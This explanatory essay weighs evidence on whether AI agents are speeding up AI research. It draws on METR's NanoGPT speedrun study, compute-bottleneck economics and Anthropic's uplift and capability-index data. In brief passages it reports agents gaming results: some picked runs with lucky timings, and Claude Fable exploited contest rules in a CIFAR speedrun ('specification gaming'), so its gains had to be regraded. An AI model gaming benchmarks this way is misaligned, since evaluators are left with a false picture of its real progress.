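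The first prediction fits an older result from RE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark that gave agents and human experts the same research engineering tasks with different time budgets. The agents did better on short budgets and the people on long ones. METR cites the same pattern in PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark on reproducing research papers. Limited reach could explain this pattern, but agents could also fall behind on long budgets because they stop too early, as Claude Opus 4.8 did in Anthropic's training-code test. The agents of 2024 were much weaker than today's, so RE-Bench can't show the time budget at which people would overtake a current agent.

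Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, claims that agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all. Redwood Research offers some support, estimating that leading models cost roughly 3 per cent as much as people on tasks that the models complete half the time. If Cunningham is right, a company's spending on agents is a poor guide to their value, because agents quickly finish the work they can do cheaply, and little is then left that is worth paying them to do.

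### The expenditure horizon

METR measures an agent's ability by its expenditure horizon, the budget at which the agent and human experts achieve the same improvement on an optimisation task. This is the point where the two curves cross. The agent achieves more than the experts on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. In the example with 100 improvements, the horizon is a little over $5,000.

To draw the agent's curve, testers run the agent from a fixed starting program and add up what they spend on the AI model and on computing for its experiments. They plot the best improvement so far at each level of spending. For the human curve, they estimate the recent cost of each further 1 per cent of improvement made by people, which is mostly the cost of their working time. Over a short stretch, this gives roughly a straight line.

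METR's better-known time horizon scores each task as passed or failed. The expenditure horizon uses the size of the improvement, so each run gives more information, and it puts labour and computing on one scale. But it needs a task that people have already worked on for a long time at a known cost, and few tasks meet that condition.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest, begun in May 2024, to train a language model as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model has 124 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Training ends when the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts unfamiliar text, falls to 3.28. Each entrant starts from the published code of the previous record.

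The first program took 45 minutes. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a speedup of 31x. METR (2026) traced where the ideas came from. Techniques copied from papers or software libraries gave 6.7x, adapted techniques gave another 3.0x, and ideas invented in the contest gave 1.6x. These factors multiply to roughly the total speedup.

One of the inventions was Muon, a method for updating a model's parameters during training. It cut the training time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, and developers have since used it to train much larger models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. The contest can therefore produce advances in AI training, although many tricks that help a tiny model may not help a large one.

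Four of the 77 records credit an AI system alongside a person. *Aster* (2026) describes one that cut the time from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds, or 1.6 per cent, by improving the program's use of memory. Two earlier systems, Hiverge and Locus, had gained 1.3 and 0.9 per cent. The fourth, Station, found that the program had been silently ignoring one of its settings, a bug people had missed for months. METR judged none of the four ideas deep, but they looked much like other recent entries. Nobody published how many attempts failed or what the runs cost, so these records can't be used to place the AI systems on a cost curve.

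### What METR's agents achieved

For its July study METR had to estimate both curves. It interviewed two contributors who had set 25 of the 82 records by then. They recalled spending about 142 hours on six records that together saved 9.8 per cent, or roughly 14 hours for each 1 per cent. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind every record from its code and discussion. The model estimated 10 hours for each 1 per cent, but its estimates for the six records were lower than the contributors' recollections. METR scaled the model's estimates up to match, giving about 16 hours for each 1 per cent. At $150 an hour that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

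Six AI models then worked alone from record 78, which takes 85.56 seconds. Each had 32 H100 chips and could spend up to $10,000 over five days. Most runs spent 70 to 90 per cent of the money on experiments.

METR then reran each apparent improvement at least 40 times. The gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, so these agents had only been selecting versions with lucky timings. The other four agents had horizons of $600 to $3,300, and METR summarises the range for all six as $0 to $3,000. GPT-5.5's final program ran about 1 per cent faster than the starting program, and Claude Opus 4.8's ran about 1.5 per cent faster.

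At $2,500 for each 1 per cent, $3,000 of human effort cuts an 85.56-second run by 1.2 per cent, or about one second. METR estimates that the human work on all the records cost roughly $250,000. An agent with a $3,000 horizon can therefore usefully replace a few days of an expert's time, but it hardly speeds up the contest.

Opus 4.8's returns fell quickly. It had gained about 1.3 per cent when it reached its horizon of $3,300. The rest of its budget, up to $6,700, added only about 0.2 percentage points, whereas people would have gained about 2.7 per cent for that money. This agrees with the first prediction of the apple-picking model. It is less clear that the agents reached a ceiling. Value for money declined steeply, but METR found that the newer models' gains kept growing by roughly the same amount each time spending doubled, well into the thousands of dollars.

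The contest's maintainer reviewed the changes made by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 and judged about 70 per cent of them good enough to merge into the public program. The rejected changes had produced a disproportionate share of the speedup, so merging only the rest would keep about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50 per cent of GPT-5.5's, leaving roughly 0.9 and 0.5 per cent respectively. The maintainer liked a faster way of loading data, which GPT-5.5 had found by studying the timings in its own logs. He rejected a change that stopped updating part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target, because it was fitted too closely to this one contest. He described most of the other changes as "fiddling with knobs". METR's horizons include the full speedup from the rejected changes.

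### How much the horizon depends on the human estimate

The human curve is the weakest part of the study. One contributor thought he had spent another 500 hours in a year thinking and chatting about the contest, which METR did not count. Nor did it count the work of researchers whose papers inspired some of the records. METR therefore recalculated the two longest horizons with other human costs:

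| Human cost of a 1% gain | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR argues that the gain at the crossing point should change less than the horizon itself. Dividing each horizon by the human cost tests this. For Opus 4.8 the gain is 1.3 per cent at the middle estimate of human cost and 1.4 per cent at the high one, so the argument holds if people's work is more expensive than METR thought. At the low estimate of $1,000 per improvement, the gain is only 0.12 per cent, because people overtake the agent almost at once.

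METR also calls its scaffold inefficient, because the agents could use all 32 chips at any time and ran many unnecessary experiments. Cheaper experiments would shift the agents' curve to the left. METR doubts that this would change the horizon dramatically, because a nearly flat curve meets the human line at about the same height wherever it starts.

AI companies may also have trained their models on the speedrun, which would inflate the results. OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed whether they did. METR saw a related problem in earlier runs that began from record 12, and left those runs out because Claude Opus 4.7 recalled later records and applied them. None of the models showed knowledge of the records after number 78. However, the program for record 78 already contained some improvements by AI agents, which would shorten the horizons under the apple-picking model.

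The study also leaves out the use of AI as an assistant, which is how most researchers use it. A person who chose the ideas and let an agent tune them might do better than either alone. METR warns that this isn't guaranteed, since people with AI help have sometimes done worse than people without it. Finding out would take an experiment comparing people with and without AI help.

### Later runs with newer models

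METR's study did not include the models that followed Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Several other groups have tested newer models, but none has estimated how much it would cost for people to achieve the same gains.

The AI company Prime Intellect used a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of seconds and allows changes only to the update method and its settings. Its first experiment, in May 2026, used two older models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that they ran about 10,000 experiments over two weeks, using some 14,000 chip-hours. Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, ahead of the human record of 2,990. But both agents had relied on methods that people published during those two weeks. When Prime Intellect accepted only new ideas, neither agent improved on the baseline. Here the agents stalled until people published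 methods they could build on. The simplest version of the apple-picking model leaves out this effect.

In August, Prime Intellect tested 18 models without internet access. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports how much of the gap each model closed between a baseline of 3,290 steps and the latest human record of 2,600. The table gives the best run for five of the models.

| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed by the end | Length of run |
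|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |

Fable 5 doubled its gain after the first day, and Opus 5 got further than Opus 4.8 in about the same time. The stronger models found much the same ideas as the weaker ones but tested them better. They repeated experiments that had borderline results, returned to ideas that had failed earlier, and removed changes that no longer helped. How far an agent gets seems to depend on how carefully it experiments as well as on its ideas.

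These percentages can't be compared with METR's, because METR's agents started from a recent record that was already hard to improve, while Prime Intellect's started far behind the human record and never caught up. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any run, and a newer model may have read more of the papers containing the winning methods. Chance also affects the results, since two runs of the same model typically differed by 54 steps after 24 hours, when Fable 5 and Opus 5 were only 35 steps apart. In a separate test by the company Intology, which Prime Intellect cites, agents recovered less than 10 per cent of five months of human progress on the speedrun.

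A contest to train an image classifier quickly gives clearer evidence that newer models can get further, because the agents started from the existing record. The LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not beat the record of 1.98 seconds, while Fable cut it by 7.6 per cent to 1.828 seconds. The testers had to regrade Fable's work by hand to remove gains that came from exploiting the rules. This is only one contest, but the result fits the apple-picking model, which predicts that a taller robot can still find apples on a tree after shorter robots have picked all they can reach.

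The strongest evidence against an early stall comes from longer runs on a wider range of tasks. *Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, giving each 12 or 24 hours on each of 25 tasks in speeding up or shrinking AI software. Of the 150 runs, 135 were still improving in the second half of their time. In 51 runs the agent set a new best score after going at least a quarter of its time without progress, so a plateau of that length does not show that an agent has reached its limit. In 29 of these 51 runs, the new score was more than 1 per cent better.

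A late gain can still be poor value for money, and without a human cost curve, Infrathon can't show whether people would have done better with the same money. It does show that testers need long runs to locate a horizon. Astra had the best overall results a quarter of the way through the allotted time, but Opus 5.5 had overtaken it by the halfway point.

### Why longer horizons matter more than one large speedup

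Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's small training program 32.64 times as fast but gained only 1.5 per cent on the speedrun, probably mainly because contestants had been making the easy improvements to the speedrun for nearly two years. A large speedup such as Anthropic's 52x result therefore shows that an agent can make easy improvements quickly, but not how far it can get once those run out.

In a second version of their model, Cunningham and Shetty let the apples feed the robot and make it taller, just as the improvements that agents find extend the reach of the next generation of AI. Suppose every further 1 per cent of the apples adds two centimetres to the robot's reach. If the next centimetre of the tree holds 0.6 per cent of the apples, one extra centimetre of reach adds another 1.2 centimetres in the following generation. The loop gain is then 1.2, and agents could keep progress going without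 human help. If that centimetre holds only 0.3 per cent, the loop gain is 0.6 and growth fades. The outcome therefore depends on how many improvements lie just above the agents' present reach, which can't be inferred from a speedup made of improvements below it.

Comparing horizons across generations of AI models would show whether harder improvements remain to be found. If each generation replaced more human effort than the last on programs that people had already optimised, such improvements would have to exist. METR's results point that way, rising from $0 for GPT-5 to $2,300 for GPT-5.5, but they come from a single run per model on one task. Longer horizons alone would also not establish a self-sustaining loop, since more computing power and staff could improve the models even if the models' own optimisations contributed nothing.

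Extending the series is difficult because the test becomes less informative over time. A newer model may have learned the records set after the old starting point, so some of its gains would come from memory. If testers start from the latest record instead, other agents may already have found the improvements the new model could make. METR suggests using several hard problems, which would at least show whether a longer horizon on one of them was a fluke.

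The measure would stop working if agents' returns fell no faster than a person's, because agents would then stay ahead at any budget and the two curves would never cross. METR says that if this happened across all the main parts of AI research, many definitions would count that research as automated. Testers could then measure agents as they now measure people, by the cost of each further 1 per cent gain.

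## Why a large speedup on one task may change little overall

Even an agent that never ran out of improvements to one program would speed up AI development only to the extent that development depends on that program. Developing an AI system takes many kinds of work, and AI helps with some much more than with others. Cunningham and colleagues think this is likely to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows because the remaining work limits it.

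### Growth spurts

Suppose a company needs two processes to train an AI system, and AI can improve only one of them. A₁ is the efficiency of the process that AI can't improve, and A₂ is the efficiency of the one it can. Each process costs 1 divided by its efficiency, and the two costs add up, so the overall efficiency *A* is given by

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

Both efficiencies start at 1. The table shows what happens when AI raises A₂ to 10 and then to 100.

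| A₂ | Cost of the process AI can't improve | Cost of the process AI improves | Total cost | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1x |
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.82x |
| 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.98x |

The first tenfold improvement cuts the total time by 45 per cent, and the next cuts the remaining time by only 8 per cent. Amdahl's law implies that the overall gain stays below 2x however high A₂ rises. A 52x speedup of this process, like the one Claude Mythos Preview achieved on Anthropic's small training program, would give an overall gain of 1.96x.

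The feedback loop also weakens, because a better A₂ improves the next AI system only by raising overall efficiency. At the start, a 1 per cent rise in A₂ raises *A* by 0.5 per cent. When A₂ is 100, the same rise adds only 0.01 per cent, about a fiftieth as much. A loop strong enough to accelerate progress at first can therefore fade even if AI remains just as good at optimising.

A spurt can also end because an algorithm nears its best possible performance. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a kernel that runs at 50 per cent efficiency can become at most twice as fast. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may still have much room to improve, so how long a spurt lasts depends on which algorithms AI is improving. The paper suggests that AI will help most where results are cheap to check, such as making a finished model run at lower cost, and less with designing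 new kinds of neural network, which are expensive to test.

A stall need not be permanent. Suppose A₂ has reached 100 and AI then learns to make the other process ten times as efficient. The total resources needed fall from 1.01 to 0.11, a further gain of about 9x. The same improvement would have given only 1.82x at the start, when the process AI could already improve still accounted for half the total.

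### More tasks or more AI workers

The two-process example doesn't allow for people moving to the work that AI can't do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) does, in a model where AI research consists of many tasks. In this model, progress in AI can increase both the share of tasks that AI can perform and the amount of AI research labour that a given stock of chips supplies.

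Even unlimited AI labour raises research output only about sixfold if AI can do half the tasks, and about 370-fold if it can do nine tenths of them. Both limits assume the value Tadepalli uses for how easily one task can make up for another. They are much higher than the 2x in the table, partly because the human researchers can all concentrate on the remaining tasks.

But making AI able to do more tasks does not increase the number of AI workers. Suppose a company employs 100 researchers and has enough chips to run AI systems that do the work of another 100. Even if AI could do every task, the company would have the equivalent of only 200 researchers. In Tadepalli's model, self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires both kinds of progress to be fast enough, and neither can replace the other.

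Jones's equation treats research labour as a single quantity, so it does not make this distinction. As Tadepalli points out, it implies that enough first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

### Narrow and broad capability

Cunningham and colleagues also consider whether AI could get rapidly better at improving algorithms without getting much better at anything else. They call the ability to improve algorithms a narrow capability. It covers tasks that can be scored clearly and checked quickly, such as making a program run faster. Broad capability, which makes AI useful in the wider economy, also requires judgement and the ability to learn efficiently in new settings, which are harder to score.

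The research loop needs only narrow capability. An AI system that becomes better at finding algorithms will find more of them, whether or not it also becomes better at running a business. Broad capability, however, may benefit less and less from each gain in efficiency. For example, suppose that three doublings of algorithmic efficiency take 12, 6 and 3 months, and add 8, 4 and 2 points to a score for broad capability. Efficiency accelerates, but the broad score rises at a constant two thirds of a point a month.

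Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a shortage of data could cause this pattern. More computing power might be enough for AI to surpass people at optimising algorithms, while a lack of suitable data holds back progress in other practical work. They consider this plausible because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation tasks.

A narrow acceleration could still have large effects. It would probably extend to other work that is easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming. The paper describes a scenario with solutions to long-standing mathematical puzzles and new materials from computational chemistry, but slow progress in messier fields.

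The paper also calls its division between narrow and broad capability a strong simplification, because narrow gains might lead to broad ones. A system optimising only for a benchmark score could discover a training method that needs far fewer examples, or one that lets a model keep learning after release. Either could help in fields where data are scarce, and so remove the obstacle that kept the acceleration narrow.

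This is possible, but the paper reports no case of it. The nearest precedent is Muon, an update method that spread from the NanoGPT speedrun to much larger models. But Muon reduced the compute that existing training needs and did not give models a new way to learn, so it is only weak evidence for the kind of spillover that would matter most.

### Whether researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments

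Even an AI system with good judgement may have to wait for experiments. Researchers often can't tell whether a new training method works until they try it, which takes computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research and development computing in 2024 for the final training of models it released, and the other 90 per cent for experiments. With a fixed number of chips, a million AI systems doing research might have far more ideas than they could test.

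How much this would slow them depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, which measures how easily one can replace the other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out the consequences for an AI company with a fixed stock of chips:

- If the elasticity is above 1, extra labour can make up for the fixed computing power. Whether progress accelerates then depends on the returns to research, as in the simpler model.
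- If it is exactly 1, extra labour always helps, but the returns to research shrink in proportion to labour's share of the input. If computing power accounts for two thirds, returns of 1.4, the median estimate for computer vision, fall to less than 0.5.
- If it is below 1, research effort has an upper limit, however many researchers there are. Progress could keep accelerating only if ideas got easier to find, and in that case a fixed number of human researchers would have been enough.

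Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from the choices of four companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. A company that can easily replace labour with computing should respond by using much more computing per employee. The 27 yearly observations gave an elasticity of 2.58, well above 1.

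They then measured computing power by how many near-frontier experiments it could run, each about as large as the company's biggest training runs. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments also grows.

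The same spending can support both conclusions because frontier experiments kept growing. If the price of a calculation falls to a tenth but a frontier training run needs 100 times as many calculations, the run costs ten times as much. A company that spends a growing share of its budget on computing is therefore either buying more of something that got cheaper, which suggests that computing can replace labour, or paying more for something it can't do without.

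Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu filled in many wages from job advertisements and similar sources, and their staff numbers include people who do no research. They also assumed that every company's research computing was always one third of its training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. That is hard to reconcile with the estimate that 90 per cent went to experiments, although the two sources may define research differently. An error in the assumed ratio would affect the elasticities only if the true ratio changed from year to year. The estimate for near-frontier experiments is especially vulnerable, because a fixed ratio means the number of such experiments never changes.

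The higher estimate also depends on how Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing. An alternative calculation lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1. They describe the results of their robustness checks as qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 would reverse the conclusion about whether labour can replace computing.

### Better and smaller experiments

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that estimates from other industries exaggerate the compute bottleneck. For example, one estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7. If that figure held for AI research, and labour and computing had equal weight, unlimited AI researchers could make software progress only about six times as fast as now. The economic estimates Forethought considered imply limits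 between 2 and 100 times the present speed.

Those estimates come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two. Automated research might raise it by many factors of ten. The estimates also describe the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers could become better and faster too. Better researchers could get more from the same chips by choosing more promising ideas, testing them in smaller models and stopping failed experiments early. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as a company's best rather than its median. The median guess was six times as fast.

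Algorithmic progress also lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips. If training becomes twice as efficient, they can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. This doesn't help if they need experiments close to the frontier, because the frontier moves forward as well. But Forethought points out that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, since the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI chips. Algorithmic progress did not slow over that period, as it should have if these experiments were the bottleneck.

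This is a good argument against an elasticity near zero, at which no number of extra researchers could have made up for the lost experiments. It is weaker against a milder bottleneck, because the research workforce grew rapidly in the same years and may have compensated for the loss. Forethought expects a bottleneck to matter mainly after AI has multiplied research labour many times over. It gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could raise effective training compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) at least 100,000-fold in less than a year.

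The argument also assumes that algorithms would have kept improving without the larger training runs. That may not be true, because some of the most important improvements work much better at large scale.

### Algorithms that need large computers

By one widely used estimate, language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They trained small language models with and without each one and compared the computation needed to reach the same accuracy.

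Most of the inventions made training less than twice as efficient. Multiplying their separate gains gave 21.7x, but using all the inventions together gave only 7.9x. Some of the gains evidently overlapped, so multiplying the reported benefits of many separate optimisations can greatly overstate their combined effect.

The largest gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older type of neural network, with the transformer, which is the basis of today's language models. This gain grew with scale. At a low level of accuracy, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern transformer, and at a higher level it needed 29 times as much. The researchers extended these trends to the much larger training runs of 2023 and combined them with published estimates for inventions they had not tested:

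| Source of the gain | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| Transformer in place of the LSTM | 352x |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training data | 3.7x |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6x |
| All together | about 3,360x |

Efficiency doubled 11.7 times in total, and the two improvements that depend on scale account for 10.4 of those doublings, or 88 per cent. A company that had kept training small models would have missed most of this progress.

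The figures for 2023 are extrapolations from models with at most 29 million parameters, and a small error in the trend for LSTMs would change them considerably. The earlier estimate of 22,000x is also 6.5 times the study's total. Better data or many small inventions might account for the difference. The study ends in 2023, so it leaves out the training methods behind more recent reasoning models.

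When gains depend on scale, the rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger transformers that all use the same efficient design, called a mixture of experts. Their advantage over LSTMs of the same scale grows by about 63 per cent a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at 2x. The comparison with LSTMs therefore shows exponential progress and the comparison with transformers shows none, even though nobody invents anything new during the series.

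The estimate of about 0.8 for the returns to research on language models used a rate of 2.5x a year from this study. The study's current version gives 2.1x for 2012 to 2023, which lowers the returns to about 0.7. Some of the measured progress may also have come from bigger computers rather than from research.

### What would happen if computing power stopped growing

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case, in which *A* is the quality of the algorithms, *T* is the computing power used for training and capability is

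C = min(A, T) · T.

The smaller of *A* and *T* counts, so better algorithms help only until *A* reaches *T*. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising *A* to 1,000 adds nothing more. If the company then doubles its computing power to 200, capability rises to 40,000, because the company can use more of the better algorithm. An AI system could keep making discoveries, but they would not raise capability until the company had more chips.

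A shortage of chips could also prevent the discoveries. In work described by Epoch AI, a team at the University of Chicago's XLab concluded that the largest past algorithmic advances had needed a lot of computing power to develop and validate. Gundlach's results suggest that this varies between advances. The transformer was already clearly better than the LSTM in small experiments, and the widening gap suggested that it would be better still at large scale. The improved balance between model size and data became valuable only in larger models, so small experiments could easily have missed it.

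The historical record may still be a poor guide to AI research on a fixed stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers found algorithms suited to large computers because their computers kept getting larger, which gave them little reason to look for methods that make the best use of a small training run. If computing power stopped growing, people or AI systems might search for such methods, as some university laboratories already do. Gundlach's experiments can't test this explanation, since they compare only algorithms that people have developed. The explanation shows how an acceleration could continue without more chips, but it doesn't show that good enough algorithms exist.

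### Experiments that could settle the question

The effects of labour and computing power are hard to separate in company records, because AI companies have increased both at once. Whitfill and Wu planned randomised trials to estimate the elasticity of substitution directly. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power.

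For example, one group of teams could have the usual resources, a second twice the researchers, a third twice the computing power and a fourth twice both. If doubling both doubled progress but doubling the researchers alone added only 5 per cent, experiments would be a serious bottleneck. If extra researchers alone produced most of the gain, computing power would matter much less.

Such a trial would be expensive. The paper suggests using AI agents in place of some of the human labour, or asking research managers how much more progress they would expect in each case. Managers' guesses would be much cheaper to collect but weaker evidence, particularly about workforces far larger than any they have managed. The paper also proposes measuring algorithmic efficiency at several scales, which would show how much of the progress depends on larger computers.

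*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether better researchers can get more from a fixed amount of computing power. It gave AI models and human experts eight new research tasks, such as choosing training data and training language models. Each participant could use one H100 chip for up to 40 hours. To separate the choice of experiments from programming skill, participants only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI agent, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran all the code.

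The researchers recruited 24 experts and compared the models with the best human attempt at each task. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently, which is like reaching in about 17 hours a result that took the expert 40. The 95 per cent range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. The leading models' advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

These results support Forethought's claim that better choices can partly replace computing power. But although models have recently become much quicker at reaching a given result, the quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has improved no faster than before. It has doubled relative to the experts' results every 14.6 months since 2023.

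The tasks also favour the models, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked results. All the experiments had to fit on one chip, so the study can't show whether good judgement would have revealed an improvement that appears only at large scale. Testing that would mean letting researchers choose among ideas in small experiments and then training large models to see whether they had chosen well.

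## Whether AI is speeding up AI research enough to sustain itself

Nobody has yet run the trials that would measure each bottleneck separately, but the bottlenecks' combined effect should be visible in the pace of research at AI companies. If AI is speeding up research as a whole, employees should get more done and models should improve faster than before. Anthropic has published figures on both, and in the autumn of 2026 it let METR examine its private data.

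### What employees report

Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance raises a researcher's or engineer's output, and the easiest way to estimate it is to ask them. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as they would have without any AI. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 describes the poll as informal. Respondents chose from a list of values on Slack, and because they volunteered, enthusiasts may be overrepresented. Anthropic expected the true uplift to be somewhat lower.

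A METR survey of technical workers, published in May 2026 and cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found self-reported uplifts of only 1.4x to 2x. The respondents had different jobs and probably weaker models, so the two results don't contradict each other. Reported uplifts have also risen quickly. By the autumn, Anthropic employees with access to the company's most capable unreleased model put their uplift at about 12x, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

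People can be wrong even about whether AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers, who thought the tools had made them faster. Today's models are far better, but the trial is still a reason to distrust the size of self-reported gains.

It is also unclear how to count work that nobody would have done without AI. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one kind of error in Anthropic's software. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years. Counting this as four years saved would give an enormous speedup, but nobody would have spent four years on it, so the work was worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time. Anthropic tried to avoid this problem in its poll by asking only about projects that staff would have worked on anyway.

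### Code and research decisions

Company records provide evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's impressions. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code merged in May. The timing suggests that AI caused the increase. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, started to rise when Claude began running code as well as suggesting it, and rose faster once models could work on their own for longer.

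But more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, because an AI system may write 400 lines where a careful engineer would have written 100, and somebody still has to review them. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Progress also depends on choosing the right experiments. Anthropic tested how well various Claude models do this, using 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher had taken an unproductive direction. It gave each model the session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's step better 51 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview's 64 per cent.

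Anthropic deliberately chose moments when its researchers had gone wrong, so these percentages don't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than the researchers. The rise between the two models is more informative because both were tested on the same moments, but it still depends on the verdicts of a judge from the same family of models.

Anthropic gave a group of AI agents the open research problem of how a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97 per cent, after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to the large models Anthropic uses in its products.

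### The trend in capability

If AI is speeding up research as a whole, models should improve faster. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index estimates benchmark difficulty and model ability together, so two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks. Progress on the index has been close to a straight line. Cunningham and colleagues treat the index as the logarithm of capability, so a straight line means a constant growth rate and a steepening line means acceleration.

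Anthropic computes its own version with additional private benchmarks. In April 2026 it fitted two straight lines to the scores of its best models, one before and one after a chosen break, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio depended heavily on where it put the break. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, progress sped up 1.86x, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break at Claude Opus 4.6, it sped up 4.3x, from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year. In the second case the later line rests on two models released two months apart, so it mostly reflects how good one of them, Mythos Preview, was. Mythos Preview's score was also especially uncertain, because few benchmarks were hard enough for it.

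Anthropic concluded that AI had not caused the change. Its most direct evidence was interviews in which the people behind the main advances said they had made them without much help from AI. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic keeps the details secret, although it gave some external reviewers more information. Anthropic also investigated several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. The contributions were real but smaller than they had first seemed, and in some cases the model had carried out a plan that a person had specified.

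Anthropic also argued, less convincingly, that the change in slope doesn't show what Mythos Preview itself can do for research, because any AI contribution to building it must have come from earlier models. But if those weaker models had already sped up progress, a stronger one would probably speed it up more.

Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, was close to the earlier trend. According to its system card, it scored 1.0 point above the line fitted to earlier models, whereas Mythos Preview had scored 5.8 points above it. At the earlier pace of 13.6 points a year, Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the trend and Opus 4.7 less than one. This would be expected if Mythos Preview was an unusually good model and the underlying pace had not changed. But Opus 4.7 was released too soon after Mythos Preview to have benefited much from its help.

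The technology writer Ramez Naam doubts that the jump was even that large. He had an AI model convert Mythos Preview's score to Epoch's public scale, and the result was less impressive. His conversion is rough, since at least one older model's score on his chart differs from the one Epoch published. But his general point is sound, because a company's index can rise faster than a public one if the company works harder on the skills its private benchmarks test.

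The strongest evidence on the other side is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November after an 11-week investigation. According to the Indian Express, METR's main estimate is that scores on Anthropic's index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the reason. It attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI, mainly to human researchers using it as an assistant.

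METR's estimate includes several models that Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks these models rule out the sceptical reading that progress made a single jump at Mythos Preview and then continued at the old pace. With public models alone, one could still argue for that reading. He also notes that estimates rose within about six weeks from at least 1.5x in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 to 1.7x in a later card and 1.9x in METR's report. He writes that, by a naive extrapolation, fully automated AI research may be less than a year away.

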